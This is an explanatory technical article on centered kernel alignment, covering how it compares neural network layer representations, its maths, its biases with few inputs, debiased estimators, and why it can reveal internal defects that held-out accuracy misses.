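# Why centered kernel alignment can expose network pathology that test accuracy misses

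## What held-out accuracy leaves unseen

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two layers of a neural network, or two separate networks, arrange the same set of inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) took the score from earlier work on kernel methods in machine learning and proposed it as a way to compare neural networks. The paper also used CKA to find an image classifier that had far more layers than it needed. The usual check on a trained network is its accuracy on examples not used in training. Accuracy depends only on the network's answers, and many different internal arrangements can produce the same answers, so a network can score well and still have something wrong inside it.

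### Basic terms

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer combines its input numbers using a table of adjustable weights, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the results to the next layer. One common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number a layer outputs is the activation of one neuron for a particular input. Training, usually by gradient descent, changes the weights in small steps to make the final outputs match the known answers for the training examples as closely as possible.

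Running a set of inputs through a network and recording the activations at one layer produces a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, defines this matrix as the layer's representation of those inputs. For example, a layer of 512 neurons represents 1,000 photographs as a 1,000-by-512 matrix, and a different set of photographs produces a different matrix. The survey separates functional similarity, which is agreement between networks in their outputs, from representational similarity, which is agreement in their activations. CKA measures representational similarity.

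The seed is the random starting point of a training run. Two seeds give two networks of the same design with different weights, even when the training data are identical.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on one layer's activations to test what information it can extract from them. If a probe on the fifth layer separates cats from dogs, that layer carries the distinction in an easily readable form, but the network's later layers may not use it.

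Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on test examples not used in training. Developers normally pick these examples at random from the same collection as the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat the result as a kind of contract about average performance on future data from the same source. The contract does not cover data from other sources or how the network reaches its answers.

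### Same answers, different representations

A network with two layers and no non-linear step is enough to show why accuracy cannot fix the internals. Write X for the inputs, one per row, and W₁ and W₂ for the weights of the two layers. The hidden layer's representation is H = XW₁ and the outputs are HW₂. Now take any invertible matrix A, meaning a matrix whose effect another matrix, A⁻¹, exactly undoes. Replace W₁ with W₁A, which turns the representation into HA, and replace W₂ with A⁻¹W₂. The outputs become

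(HA)(A⁻¹W₂) = H(AA⁻¹)W₂ = HW₂.

Each possible input still produces the same output as before, so held-out accuracy and any other measure that depends only on the outputs stay the same too.

For example, suppose the hidden layer has two neurons, three inputs produce the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the second layer adds the two activations. The outputs are 1, 1 and 2. Let A multiply the first neuron by ten. The activations become (10, 0), (0, 1) and (10, 1), the second layer's weights become 0.1 and 1, and the outputs are still 1, 1 and 2. But the third input, which was at distance 1 from each of the others, is now at distance 1 from the first and 10 from the second. A rotation would have preserved all the distances. CKA is unaffected by rotations but changes under uneven stretching like this.

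Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived equations for every pair of weight matrices with which a two-layer linear network reaches the lowest possible training error. They found that these solutions allow almost any hidden representation. In one demonstration, the network had to link items to their places in a hierarchy, and the researchers picked a solution whose hidden activations, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. The network still solved the task, but the similarities between items in the hidden layer no longer reflected the hierarchy. Two networks can also share a hidden representation and compute different things from it, because their second-layer weights can differ.

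Hidden representations vary much less within two families of solutions that Braun and colleagues studied. One family keeps the weights as small as possible overall, and the other keeps the hidden activations and the second layer's weights as small as possible. Within either family, the training data fully determine how similar each pair of inputs is in the hidden layer, so the representations can differ only by rotations and reflections.

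A network can perform well on new data without belonging to these families. Its error on unseen examples depends on the product W₁W₂, in which A and its inverse cancel, and so does the extra error caused by noise in the inputs. But A does affect the extra error caused by noise in the weights. Braun and colleagues showed that, for suitably scaled noise, this error grows with the sum of the squared hidden activations plus the sum of the squared second-layer weights, where A does not cancel. In the three-input example, that sum is 6 before the stretch and about 203 after it, so small disturbances to the weights increase the error far more in the stretched network, even though its outputs are the same.

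A ReLU between the layers rules out most choices of A, because the first layer can no longer produce the transformed activations. Some changes still leave the network's output exactly the same. One can reorder the neurons, or multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. One can also pad the layer with idle neurons that have no outgoing weight, or duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. Braun and colleagues tried such changes on ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons that classify handwritten digits. Without noise, test error did not rise. With noise in the weights, the rescaled and padded networks got worse faster than the originals. In another experiment, they required only that the predicted labels on the training set stay the same, and used an optimiser to arrange the activations of 1,024 training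 images into a picture of two elephants.

The same freedom affects linear probes. A probe trained on H will generally fail on HA, and Braun and colleagues found that a fixed linear decoder degraded quickly as they moved a network through equally good solutions. But a probe retrained on HA can absorb A⁻¹ into its weights and recover the same answers, so retrained probes can give the same result for two representations with very different geometry.

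When two models' outputs agree only approximately, their representations can differ in more ways than the matrix A allows. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied a family of models that includes ordinary classifiers and many language models. If two such models assign exactly the same probabilities to every answer, and their representations use every available dimension, their final representations can differ only by an invertible linear map. This isn't guaranteed if the probabilities are only very close. The researchers constructed pairs of models whose outputs are arbitrarily close on average even though no linear map carries one model's representation onto the other's.

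They saw something similar in practice when they trained the same design twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between the final representations was only 0.55. This similarity score ignores invertible linear maps and has a maximum of 1. One network placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other between automobiles and horses. Each network had only two dimensions in which to arrange all ten classes, so this is an extreme case. In further experiments on artificial data, networks with wider layers ended up more alike.

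Training does constrain representations. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained from different seeds spread the CIFAR-10 images along similar main directions. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a stronger result for networks with no neurons to spare on sufficiently hard tasks. If two such networks match up to a linear map at the last layer, they also match at every earlier layer, and even their individual neurons correspond. Modern networks typically have many more parameters than their tasks require, so the theorem narrows the freedom that Braun and colleagues describe but does not remove it.

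### When an internal difference is a defect

The invertible-matrix argument limits what both accuracy and CKA can show. Accuracy cannot distinguish H from HA, so it cannot expose a fault in HA. By the same reasoning, a difference between HA and H is no evidence of a fault. An unusual CKA score shows that representations differ or resemble each other, and either can happen in a healthy network.

A pathology here means an internal property of a trained network that is a defect by a stated criterion, which can't be based on the similarity score itself. Sensitivity to noise in the weights would be a reasonable criterion for a network that must run on hardware that stores weights imprecisely. The stretched network above is defective by that criterion, but on hardware that stores weights exactly, it would be different without being defective.

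Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, apply the phrase "representational pathology" to a network that draws a skull. The network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so a single picture shows everything it does. The original skull network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by selecting the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network by gradient descent to copy the picture. Its output is effectively identical, but its internals are different. In the Picbreeder network, the skull's left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and changing one weight can open the mouth or close an eye. In the copy, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the whole image. By the paper's criterion, a network should encode a regularity such as symmetry once and reuse it,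 so that small changes to the weights produce coherent variations.

That criterion matters only if someone intends to change the network. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) further trained Picbreeder networks and gradient-descent copies on one region of the picture. They trained each network towards a variation, such as an open mouth, and then back to the original, for 30 cycles, and measured the damage to the rest of the picture. Across four such variations, the damage was significantly greater in the copies. In a control where the variation was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, the Picbreeder network also degraded badly.

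The four variations came from changing single weights in the Picbreeder networks, which might have favoured those networks. Lehman and Stanley therefore made two new targets with an image-editing model, and the advantage held, although not every target they tried worked equally well. Their results support calling the copy's internals a defect for someone who wants to make later changes that fit the structure of the picture, but not for someone who only wants the skull drawn.

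### How accuracy misses a defect

Held-out accuracy can miss a pathology in three ways. One is that the pathology leaves accuracy unchanged. The copied skull, for example, matches the original so closely that any score based on the picture would be the same for both networks. Evidence of the defect then has to come from the activations or from a further test, such as Lehman and Stanley's retraining.

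Accuracy can also fall without indicating where the problem is or what caused it. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of an image classifier eight times, its accuracy dropped. CKA showed that more than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last layer's, which the accuracy figure alone could not reveal. In such a case, the developer already knows something is wrong, and CKA can help locate it.

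Finally, the defect may appear only on inputs that the test set lacks. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Those marks would be absent when the classifier was used to help make the diagnosis. Performance on such inputs can also vary with the seed. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports that a speech-recognition system's word error rates across six seeds differed by 0.04 points on held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, which resembled the training data, and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection.

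CKA compares representations only on the inputs that someone chose to run, so it does not by itself solve the problem of missing inputs. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two networks can agree on one set of inputs, perhaps because the examples are easy, and disagree on another. Their activations can likewise be similar on one set and different on another. Finding out whether a skin-lesion classifier depends on ink still requires photographs with and without ink.

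## How centered kernel alignment is calculated and what drives the score

To compare two layers, CKA builds a table for each one showing how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, then measures how closely the two tables agree. This doesn't require matching neurons between the layers. The layers can have different widths or belong to different networks, as long as both receive the same inputs in the same order.

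### From activations to a score

An example with four pictures and two layers of two neurons each is small enough to work through by hand:

| Picture | Activations in layer X | Activations in layer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Drawing of a cat | (1.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −1.5) |
| Photograph of a truck | (−1.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 1.5) |
| Drawing of a truck | (−1.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, −1.5) |

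In both layers, the first neuron is positive for cats and negative for trucks, and the second is positive for photographs and negative for drawings. But in layer X, the two photographs are 3 apart and the photograph and drawing of the cat are 1 apart, while in layer Y these distances are swapped.

The Gram matrix is the table of similarities between every pair of inputs. Linear CKA measures similarity with the dot product, which multiplies two inputs' activations neuron by neuron and adds the results. For a representation X with one row per input, the Gram matrix is K = XXᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. In layer X, the photograph of the cat has a similarity of 2.5 with itself, 2 with the drawing of the cat, −2 with the photograph of the truck and −2.5 with the drawing of the truck. The matching entries of L = YYᵀ are 2.5, −2, 2 and −2.5. The other rows contain the same numbers in a different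 order.

Comparing the tables means multiplying each entry of K by the matching entry of L and adding the products. A pair of inputs raises the total if its similarity has the same sign in both layers, and lowers it if the signs differ. Here each row contributes 6.25 − 4 − 4 + 6.25 = 4.5, and the total is 18.

Kornblith and colleagues point out that the same total comes from comparing neurons:

sum of (K × L, entry by entry) = ‖YᵀX‖²,

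where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX is the dot product of one neuron in Y with one neuron in X, taken over all the inputs. In the example these entries are 3, 0, 0 and 3, and their squares again add up to 18. The second route saves a lot of memory when inputs outnumber neurons. With 10,000 inputs and 512 neurons in each layer, a Gram matrix has 100 million entries and YᵀX has about 262,000.

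### Centring and normalising

Raw activations need a correction before this comparison. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so any neuron that responds to some of the inputs has an average above zero, and this offset makes the inputs look more alike. Suppose the first neuron in both layers gave values 10 higher for every picture. The differences between the pictures would not change, but the agreement between the two tables, on a scale from 0 to 1, would rise from 0.22 to 0.99.

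Centring subtracts each neuron's average over the inputs, which removes the offset. The equivalent operation on a Gram matrix K is HKH, with H = I − 11ᵀ/n, where n is the number of inputs, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. In the four-picture example, the neurons already average zero, so centring changes nothing.

Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) argued for centring in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*. They studied kernel methods, which make predictions using a kernel, a chosen function that measures the similarity between inputs. To tell which kernels would work well, they compared each kernel's Gram matrix with one built from the correct labels. Cristianini and colleagues had proposed this comparison in 2001 without centring, but Cortes and colleagues found that the uncentred score could be misleading. On a dataset called splice, its correlation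 with accuracy across kernels was −0.45, so kernels with higher scores tended to perform worse. The correlation for the centred score was 0.95. The centred score also did better on the four other datasets they tried, although the gap was small on three of them.

The next ingredient is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. The usual estimate is

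HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²,

where tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. This is the sum of products from before, taken over the centred Gram matrices and divided by (n − 1)². With dot products as the similarity, it equals the sum of the squared covariances between every neuron in one layer and every neuron in the other. In the example it is 18/9 = 2. A value of zero means that no neuron in X has any linear correlation with any neuron in Y, although the layers could still have a non-linear relationship.

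HSIC depends on the size of the activations. Doubling every activation in one layer multiplies it by four, even though the arrangement of the inputs has not changed. CKA divides this out:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)).

The factors of (n − 1)² cancel. For linear CKA, with every column of X and Y centred, the formula becomes

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖).

In the example, ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ are both √82, so CKA is 18/82, or about 0.22.

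The score is the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, each flattened into a vector. It cannot be negative because its numerator is a sum of squares, and it reaches 1, the maximum for any cosine, only when one matrix is a multiple of the other.

Statisticians and neuroscientists used close relatives of CKA before Kornblith and colleagues applied it to neural networks. With dot products, CKA equals the RV coefficient, which statisticians have used since the 1970s. Neuroscientists compare brain recordings with representational similarity analysis, which often starts from a table of distances between stimuli. If the distances are squared Euclidean, centring the table gives the centred Gram matrix multiplied by −2, so the two methods use the same information. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) rely on this link in *Centered Kernel Distance*, where they also prove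 that CKA has no unbiased estimator.

### Changes that leave the score the same

Rotating a representation does not affect CKA because it leaves the Gram matrix unchanged. If U is a rotation, then UUᵀ = I, and the Gram matrix of XU is XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The same holds for reflections and for reordering the neurons. Multiplying every activation by the same positive number also leaves CKA unchanged, because the normalisation cancels the factor.

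Multiplying X by an invertible matrix A usually changes the score, because AAᵀ does not usually cancel out of XAAᵀXᵀ. The two layers in the example differ by such a matrix, which divides the first neuron's activations by three and multiplies the second's by three. A following layer could undo this change, as with the stretched network earlier, but CKA is still only 0.22.

This looks like a flaw in the measure, and some earlier researchers preferred scores that stay the same under every invertible linear map. The best known, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), finds a combination of neurons in each layer so that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. CCA gives the two example layers a perfect score of 1.

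One of Kornblith and colleagues' two objections to such scores is a theorem about wide layers. Suppose a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and the inputs' activations are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Then an invertible matrix A can turn these activations, X, into any other linearly independent set of the same size, Y. Adding rows to X and Y until both are square and invertible gives X′ and Y′, and setting A = X′⁻¹Y′ gives XA = Y. A score that ignores A must therefore treat X and Y as the same, so every such layer gets an identical score against any third representation, even if one layer is trained and another is filled with random numbers.

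This condition is easy to meet in image networks. A layer that applies 64 filters at 56 × 56 positions has 200,704 activations per image, so a score of this kind would need more than 200,000 images to distinguish between such layers.

Their other objection is that invertible maps do not all affect training in the same way. In a linear model, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. If training stops early, or the model has more weights than it needs, the solution also depends on the scale of the inputs. Distances between activations also carry useful information, which style-transfer programs rely on to repaint one picture in the manner of another. Rotating the inputs of a linear model, by contrast, does not affect how gradient descent proceeds, and if the random starting weights favour no direction, a fixed rotation of the activations does not change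 the range of likely training runs.

These arguments concern what training tends to produce, so they do not show that an uneven stretch harms a network. Yamins and Nayebi give an example using representational similarity analysis. They start with a network that has one neuron for each of two features, then copy the first neuron many times and adjust the outgoing weights so that the outputs stay the same. The similarity score between the two versions stays below 1 however many copies they make. Linear CKA responds to copying in the same way, because each copy adds to that feature's share of the Gram matrix.

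### High-variance directions decide the score

Rewriting the formula in terms of principal components shows what the score responds to. A principal component is a direction in activation space along which a representation varies, and the components come in order of how much variance they carry. Each one gives every input a position along its direction. Let uᵢ be the list of those positions for the i-th component of X, rescaled so that their squares add up to 1. The variance that the component carries is proportional to a number λᵢ, called an eigenvalue of the Gram matrix. The centred Gram matrix is then a weighted sum of simple tables, one for each component:

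K = λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + λ₂u₂u₂ᵀ + …

Writing μⱼ and vⱼ for the same quantities in Y gives L = μ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + μ₂v₂v₂ᵀ + … Multiplying the tables uᵢuᵢᵀ and vⱼvⱼᵀ entry by entry and adding up the products gives (uᵢ·vⱼ)², the squared cosine of the angle between the two lists. Within one layer the lists are at right angles to each other, so comparing K with itself leaves only the squared eigenvalues. Putting these together,

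CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / √(Σᵢλᵢ² × Σⱼμⱼ²).

Every component of one layer meets every component of the other, and each meeting counts in proportion to the product of their variances.

Across the four pictures, the pattern u₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 separates cats from trucks, and u₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, at right angles to u₁, separates photographs from drawings. Their eigenvalues are 9 and 1 in layer X, and 1 and 9 in layer Y. The numerator of CKA is 9 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 18 and the denominator is 9² + 1² = 82, which gives the same 0.22 as before. If the eigenvalues were 100 and 1 in one layer and 1 and 100 in the other, CKA would be 0.02.

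In all of these cases, a linear classifier can read both patterns perfectly from either layer just by checking whether the relevant neuron is above or below zero. The low score reflects a difference in how strongly each layer expresses the two patterns rather than a loss of information.

The weighting can also hide large differences. Two layers might each have 51 principal components. The first carries half of the variance and is identical in both layers. The other 50 carry 1% each and are uncorrelated between the layers, so half of the variance is completely different. Yet CKA is 0.5² / (0.5² + 50 × 0.01²), or about 0.98, because it weights each pair of components by the product of their eigenvalues. The first component has 50 times the variance of any other, but it counts 2,500 times as much. Deleting one of the small components from a layer would leave a CKA of 0.9998 with the original,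 even if a linear probe could read that component without error before the deletion.

The participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², measures how concentrated the variance is. It equals the number of components when they all carry the same variance. In the 51-component example, it is only about 3.9.

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) describes the limiting case. As the first component's share of the variance approaches 100% in both layers, CKA approaches (u₁·v₁)², the squared cosine similarity between the layers' first components. If that cosine is 0.9, CKA will be close to 0.81 whatever the remaining components contain. A few inputs with very large activations can create such a dominant component, as can a single input moved far enough from the rest.

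Noise can dominate the score in a similar way. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) calculates CKA for two representations that are the same except that one also contains strong random noise spread over many dimensions. With k dimensions of shared signal and P inputs, CKA is at most roughly √(k/P). For 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.1, even though both representations still contain the whole signal.

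*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) shows that CKA and CCA both measure how well the outputs of the best linear probes on two layers agree, averaged over many possible tasks. The two scores differ in the penalty on the probe's weights. Let z be a list of independent random target values with mean zero, one for each input. Under a very heavy penalty, the probe's weights become proportional to Xᵀz and its outputs to XXᵀz, which is Kz. The average dot product of Kz and Lz over many random targets is proportional to the numerator of CKA. Without a penalty, the probe can amplify a weak pattern as much as fitting the targets requires, and the same averaging leads to CCA.

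In the four-picture example, a heavily penalised probe for telling photographs from drawings gives a signal nine times stronger from layer Y than from layer X. If two layers have a low CKA but unpenalised probes are equally accurate on both, this therefore suggests that both layers contain the information the probes tested, but at different strengths.

Ignoring small components helps if they differ from one training run to the next. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained from different seeds shared only a few main directions. In the last hidden layer, which has 64 neurons, the networks shared about ten, the same as the number of classes. CKA concentrates on these shared directions, but a defect confined to a direction with little variance will barely change the score.

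### Matching layers across ten networks

To test whether similarity scores can match corresponding layers across networks, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which classify images by sliding small filters across them. All ten had the same ten-layer design and learned from CIFAR-10 but started from different seeds, so every layer had a known counterpart in each of the other networks. For each layer, the researchers found the layer in another network with the highest similarity score and checked whether it was the counterpart. They left out the final output layer, so random guessing would succeed about one time in nine.

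Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, which predicts one layer's activations from another's. Five scores based on canonical correlations were right 1.4% to 15.1% of the time, including one that first discards low-variance components and one that weights the correlations by their importance to one of the two layers.

The table sets three of the measures beside the two invented examples. The CCA score here is the average squared correlation.

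| Measure | How it weights components | Four-picture example | 51-component example | Correct matches in the CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | All equally | 1 | 0.02 | 10.6% |
| Linear regression | By variance in the predicted layer | 1 | 0.50 | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | By variance in both layers | 0.22 | 0.98 | 99.3% |

Kornblith and colleagues show that all three belong to one family, in which a penalty controls how much low-variance components count. They leave open whether another weighting would work better than CKA's.

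Normalisation matters too. Linear HSIC, which is linear CKA without the final division, found only 22.2% of the counterparts. The choice of kernel made less difference. A radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which gives nearby inputs a similarity close to 1 and distant ones a similarity close to 0, matched linear CKA's 99.3% when the kernel's width was 0.8 times the median distance between inputs. The share fell to 80.6% at 0.2 times the median, where only close neighbours count for much.

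The poor results for CCA may be partly due to the width of the layers. The first layers of these CNNs have 16,384 activations per image, and the comparison used 50,000 images, which is too many for the theorem about wide layers to apply exactly. But even a random representation of that width would explain about a third of the variation in any other representation, so the widest layers may look similar to any other layer. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA's standard estimate also rises with the number of neurons relative to inputs.

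A second experiment fits that explanation. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained to translate English into German. All the layers had the same width, and the comparison used 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words). Every measure did far better than chance, but linear CKA was no longer the best. Its success rate ranged from 73.6% to 95.6%, depending on which of four points within each of the 12 sublayers the activations came from, while CCA's ranged from 87.8% to 95.3%. At the point where linear CKA did worst, RBF CKA with a width of 0.4 reached 98.1%. Linear CKA's 99.3% success rate on the CNNs is good evidence that it can recognise corresponding layers in such networks, but it does not establish that linear CKA is the best measure for every design.

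The Transformers also contained a pattern that CCA cannot detect. Their sublayers alternate between attention, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Before each of these operations, the network multiplies every channel of the representation by a separate learned number. After this multiplication, CKA heat maps, which show the score for every pair of layers as a grid, had a checkerboard pattern because attention sublayers resembled each other more than they resembled feed-forward sublayers. CCA gave identical scores before and after the multiplication because uneven rescaling is one of the invertible maps that don't change its score.

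## Measuring a trained network: inputs, layers, estimator and baselines

To make a CKA heat map, one runs a set of inputs through the network, records the activations of each layer and scores every pair of layers. Choices at each step can change the map. The estimator matters most when the layers are wide and the inputs are few, because the standard formula can then give two unrelated representations a score close to 1.

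### Choosing the inputs

The held-out test set is a sensible default because the map and the accuracy then describe the network on the same inputs. Kornblith and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 test set for the heat maps they searched for pathology. Nguyen and colleagues used the full test set even for networks trained on a fraction of the training images, which kept the maps comparable. Inputs suspected of exposing a defect, such as the photographs with ink marks, may need a separate map.

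A classifier learns similar representations for images of the same class, so two layers might have high CKA only because both separate the classes. To check this, Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA within each CIFAR-10 class and averaged the results. The averages were similar to the scores for all the images together, so class separation alone did not explain the similarity between representations.

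Randomness used in training, such as image flips and dropout, should be off so that the same input always produces the same activations.

### Recording activations

Nguyen and colleagues recorded every intermediate representation, so their maps have many more rows than the network's stated depth, which counts only convolutional layers. Recording only the output of each group of layers takes less computation, but it hides differences within the group.

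A convolutional layer produces one activation for each filter at each position in the image. Treating every combination of filter and position as a separate neuron preserves spatial information, but the layer of 64 filters described earlier then has 200,704 columns. Averaging each filter over all positions leaves only 64 columns but discards the spatial information.

There is a similar choice for text, where each row can represent one token or a whole text. Kornblith and colleagues used one row per token when they compared translation networks, so a sentence took up about 25 rows on average. A single row for a whole text can be taken from the last token or averaged over several tokens.

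The choice of which tokens to average can change the CKA score a great deal. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-14B 1,024 picture captions, asked it to imagine each scene, and compared its last layer with an image model's representation of the actual pictures. Averaging over the prompt tokens gave a CKA of 0.184, while averaging over the tokens in the model's reply gave 0.410. The average scored higher than any single token for generated tokens but not for prompt tokens, perhaps because the early tokens in a prompt carry no information about the later ones. A difference between two heat maps therefore means little unless both use the same rule for tokens.

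Before computing similarities, Wang and colleagues also clipped extreme activations and scaled each text's activations to the same norm. These steps stop a few unusual inputs from dominating the score. But they can also hide a defect that appears only on those inputs, so the first map used for diagnosis should be computed from the raw activations.

### Choosing a kernel

Linear CKA is the usual choice. It has no settings to adjust, and its score can be broken down by principal component, which helps explain an odd pattern. RBF CKA requires a kernel width, but Alvarez proved in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit* that it converges to linear CKA as the width grows.

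The gap between linear and RBF CKA scores is at most a constant times (ρ/σ)², where σ is the kernel's width divided by the median distance between inputs, and ρ is the largest distance divided by the median. With many neurons, distances often become nearly equal and ρ approaches 1, so the scores differ noticeably only for small widths. Outliers raise ρ and allow a larger gap. An RBF map with a width below ρ can therefore be a useful second check if the relationships between close neighbours matter.

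### Why few inputs inflate the score

Suppose X and Y each have n rows and p columns of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The two matrices are unrelated, so their CKA should be zero.

Each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix K = XXᵀ is an input's similarity with itself, a sum of p squares that is about p. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of p products of unrelated numbers. It averages zero, but its square averages p. The same holds for L = YYᵀ.

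CKA multiplies K and L entry by entry and adds up the products. Off the diagonal, positive and negative products cancel on average. On the diagonal every product is about p², and the n of them add up to np². Comparing K with itself gives the same np² from the diagonal plus about n²p from the other entries, so

CKA ≈ np² / (np² + n²p) = p / (p + n).

Centring barely changes this result. With 2,000 neurons and 500 inputs, two unrelated representations score about 0.8.

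| Neurons in each layer | 500 inputs | 2,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 512 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 200,704 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Bringing the chance score down to 0.05 takes 19 times as many inputs as neurons, or 38,000 inputs for a layer of 2,000.

Neurons in a trained network are correlated, which reduces the inflation. By the same argument, the chance score is then roughly R/(R + n), where R is the participation ratio and n is the number of inputs. If a layer of 2,000 neurons has a participation ratio of 4, its chance score with 500 inputs is below 0.01. The values in the table are therefore close to a worst case for each width, and the real inflation varies from layer to layer.

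Related representations get inflated scores too. Gröger and colleagues prove this for pairs of random representations that share part of their variation. With the number of inputs fixed, the estimate approaches 1 as the layers get wider, whatever the true value. If the true value is c, the averages above give an estimate of about (p + cn)/(p + n). With 2,000 neurons (p), 500 inputs (n) and a true CKA of 0.25, the estimate is 0.85, barely above the 0.80 for unrelated representations. This inflation alone could make a group of wide layers look redundant on a heat map.

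### Debiased CKA

The inflation comes from the diagonals, where every entry is positive even if the layers are unrelated. Debiased CKA removes them. It replaces HSIC with an unbiased estimate by Song and colleagues:

HSIC₁(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

K̃ and L̃ are the uncentred Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal, and 1 is a column of ones. The first term sums the products of matching entries, and the other two do the centring. Dividing HSIC₁(K, L) by √(HSIC₁(K, K) × HSIC₁(L, L)) gives debiased CKA. It is called "debiased" rather than "unbiased" because a ratio of unbiased estimates can still be slightly biased.

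Debiased CKA can be negative, and slightly negative values are normal for unrelated representations. Very small samples give erratic results. The formula needs at least four inputs, and for the four pictures in the earlier example it gives −0.32, while the standard formula gives 0.22.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared the two estimators on random data. They kept one matrix at 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns and varied the other from 10 to 250,000 columns. The standard score rose steadily with the number of columns. An approximation they cite, which extends the formula above to unequal widths, gives a rise from about 0.07 to about 0.71. The debiased score stayed near zero throughout.

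Murphy and colleagues then compared two image classifiers with brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 of the same images. Shuffling the scans so that they no longer matched the images hardly changed the standard score, but it reduced the debiased score to about zero. With the scans in the correct order, the debiased score was small but positive for early visual areas, and it matched those areas to the classifiers' early layers, as previous research had done. They suggest that the standard score responds partly to the general structure of brain data. The derivation above supports this, because shuffling reorders the diagonal entries but leaves them all positive.

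The correction matters less with many inputs, but it does no harm. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) used the unbiased HSIC estimate on 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 or 2,048 neurons. After shuffling, debiased CKA was at most 0.00054, whereas the standard formula would have given about 0.04 to 0.08 for independent neurons.

Debiasing corrects for a limited sample of inputs, but not for a limited sample of neurons. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that when both inputs and neurons are sampled, the usual debiased score can be arbitrarily low even for perfectly aligned representations. Brain researchers cannot avoid this problem because they record only some of the neurons. Anyone with access to a network's activations can avoid it by recording every neuron, but dropping neurons at random to save memory brings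 it back unless the estimator corrects for it.

### Computing the map in batches

Storing 200,704 activations for each of 10,000 images takes about 8 gigabytes for a single layer at four bytes per number. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by processing the images in small batches:

1. Run 256 inputs through the network and compute a 256 × 256 Gram matrix for each layer.
2. Calculate HSIC₁ for every pair of layers, including each layer with itself, and add the results to running totals.
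3. Discard the activations and continue until every test input has appeared once.
4. Shuffle the test set into new batches and repeat, for ten passes in all.
5. Divide each pair's total by the square root of the product of the two layers' totals with themselves.

The method averages HSIC₁ over random batches and only then divides to get CKA. Nguyen and colleagues proved that this average converges to the HSIC₁ of the whole test set as the number of passes grows. HSIC₁ is an average over all groups of four different inputs, and random batches give every group the same chance of appearing together, so all groups count equally in the long run.

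The unbiased estimate is essential here because the standard formula would inflate the score of every 256-input batch. With 2,000 independent neurons, the chance score would be 0.89, and averaging more batches would not lower it.

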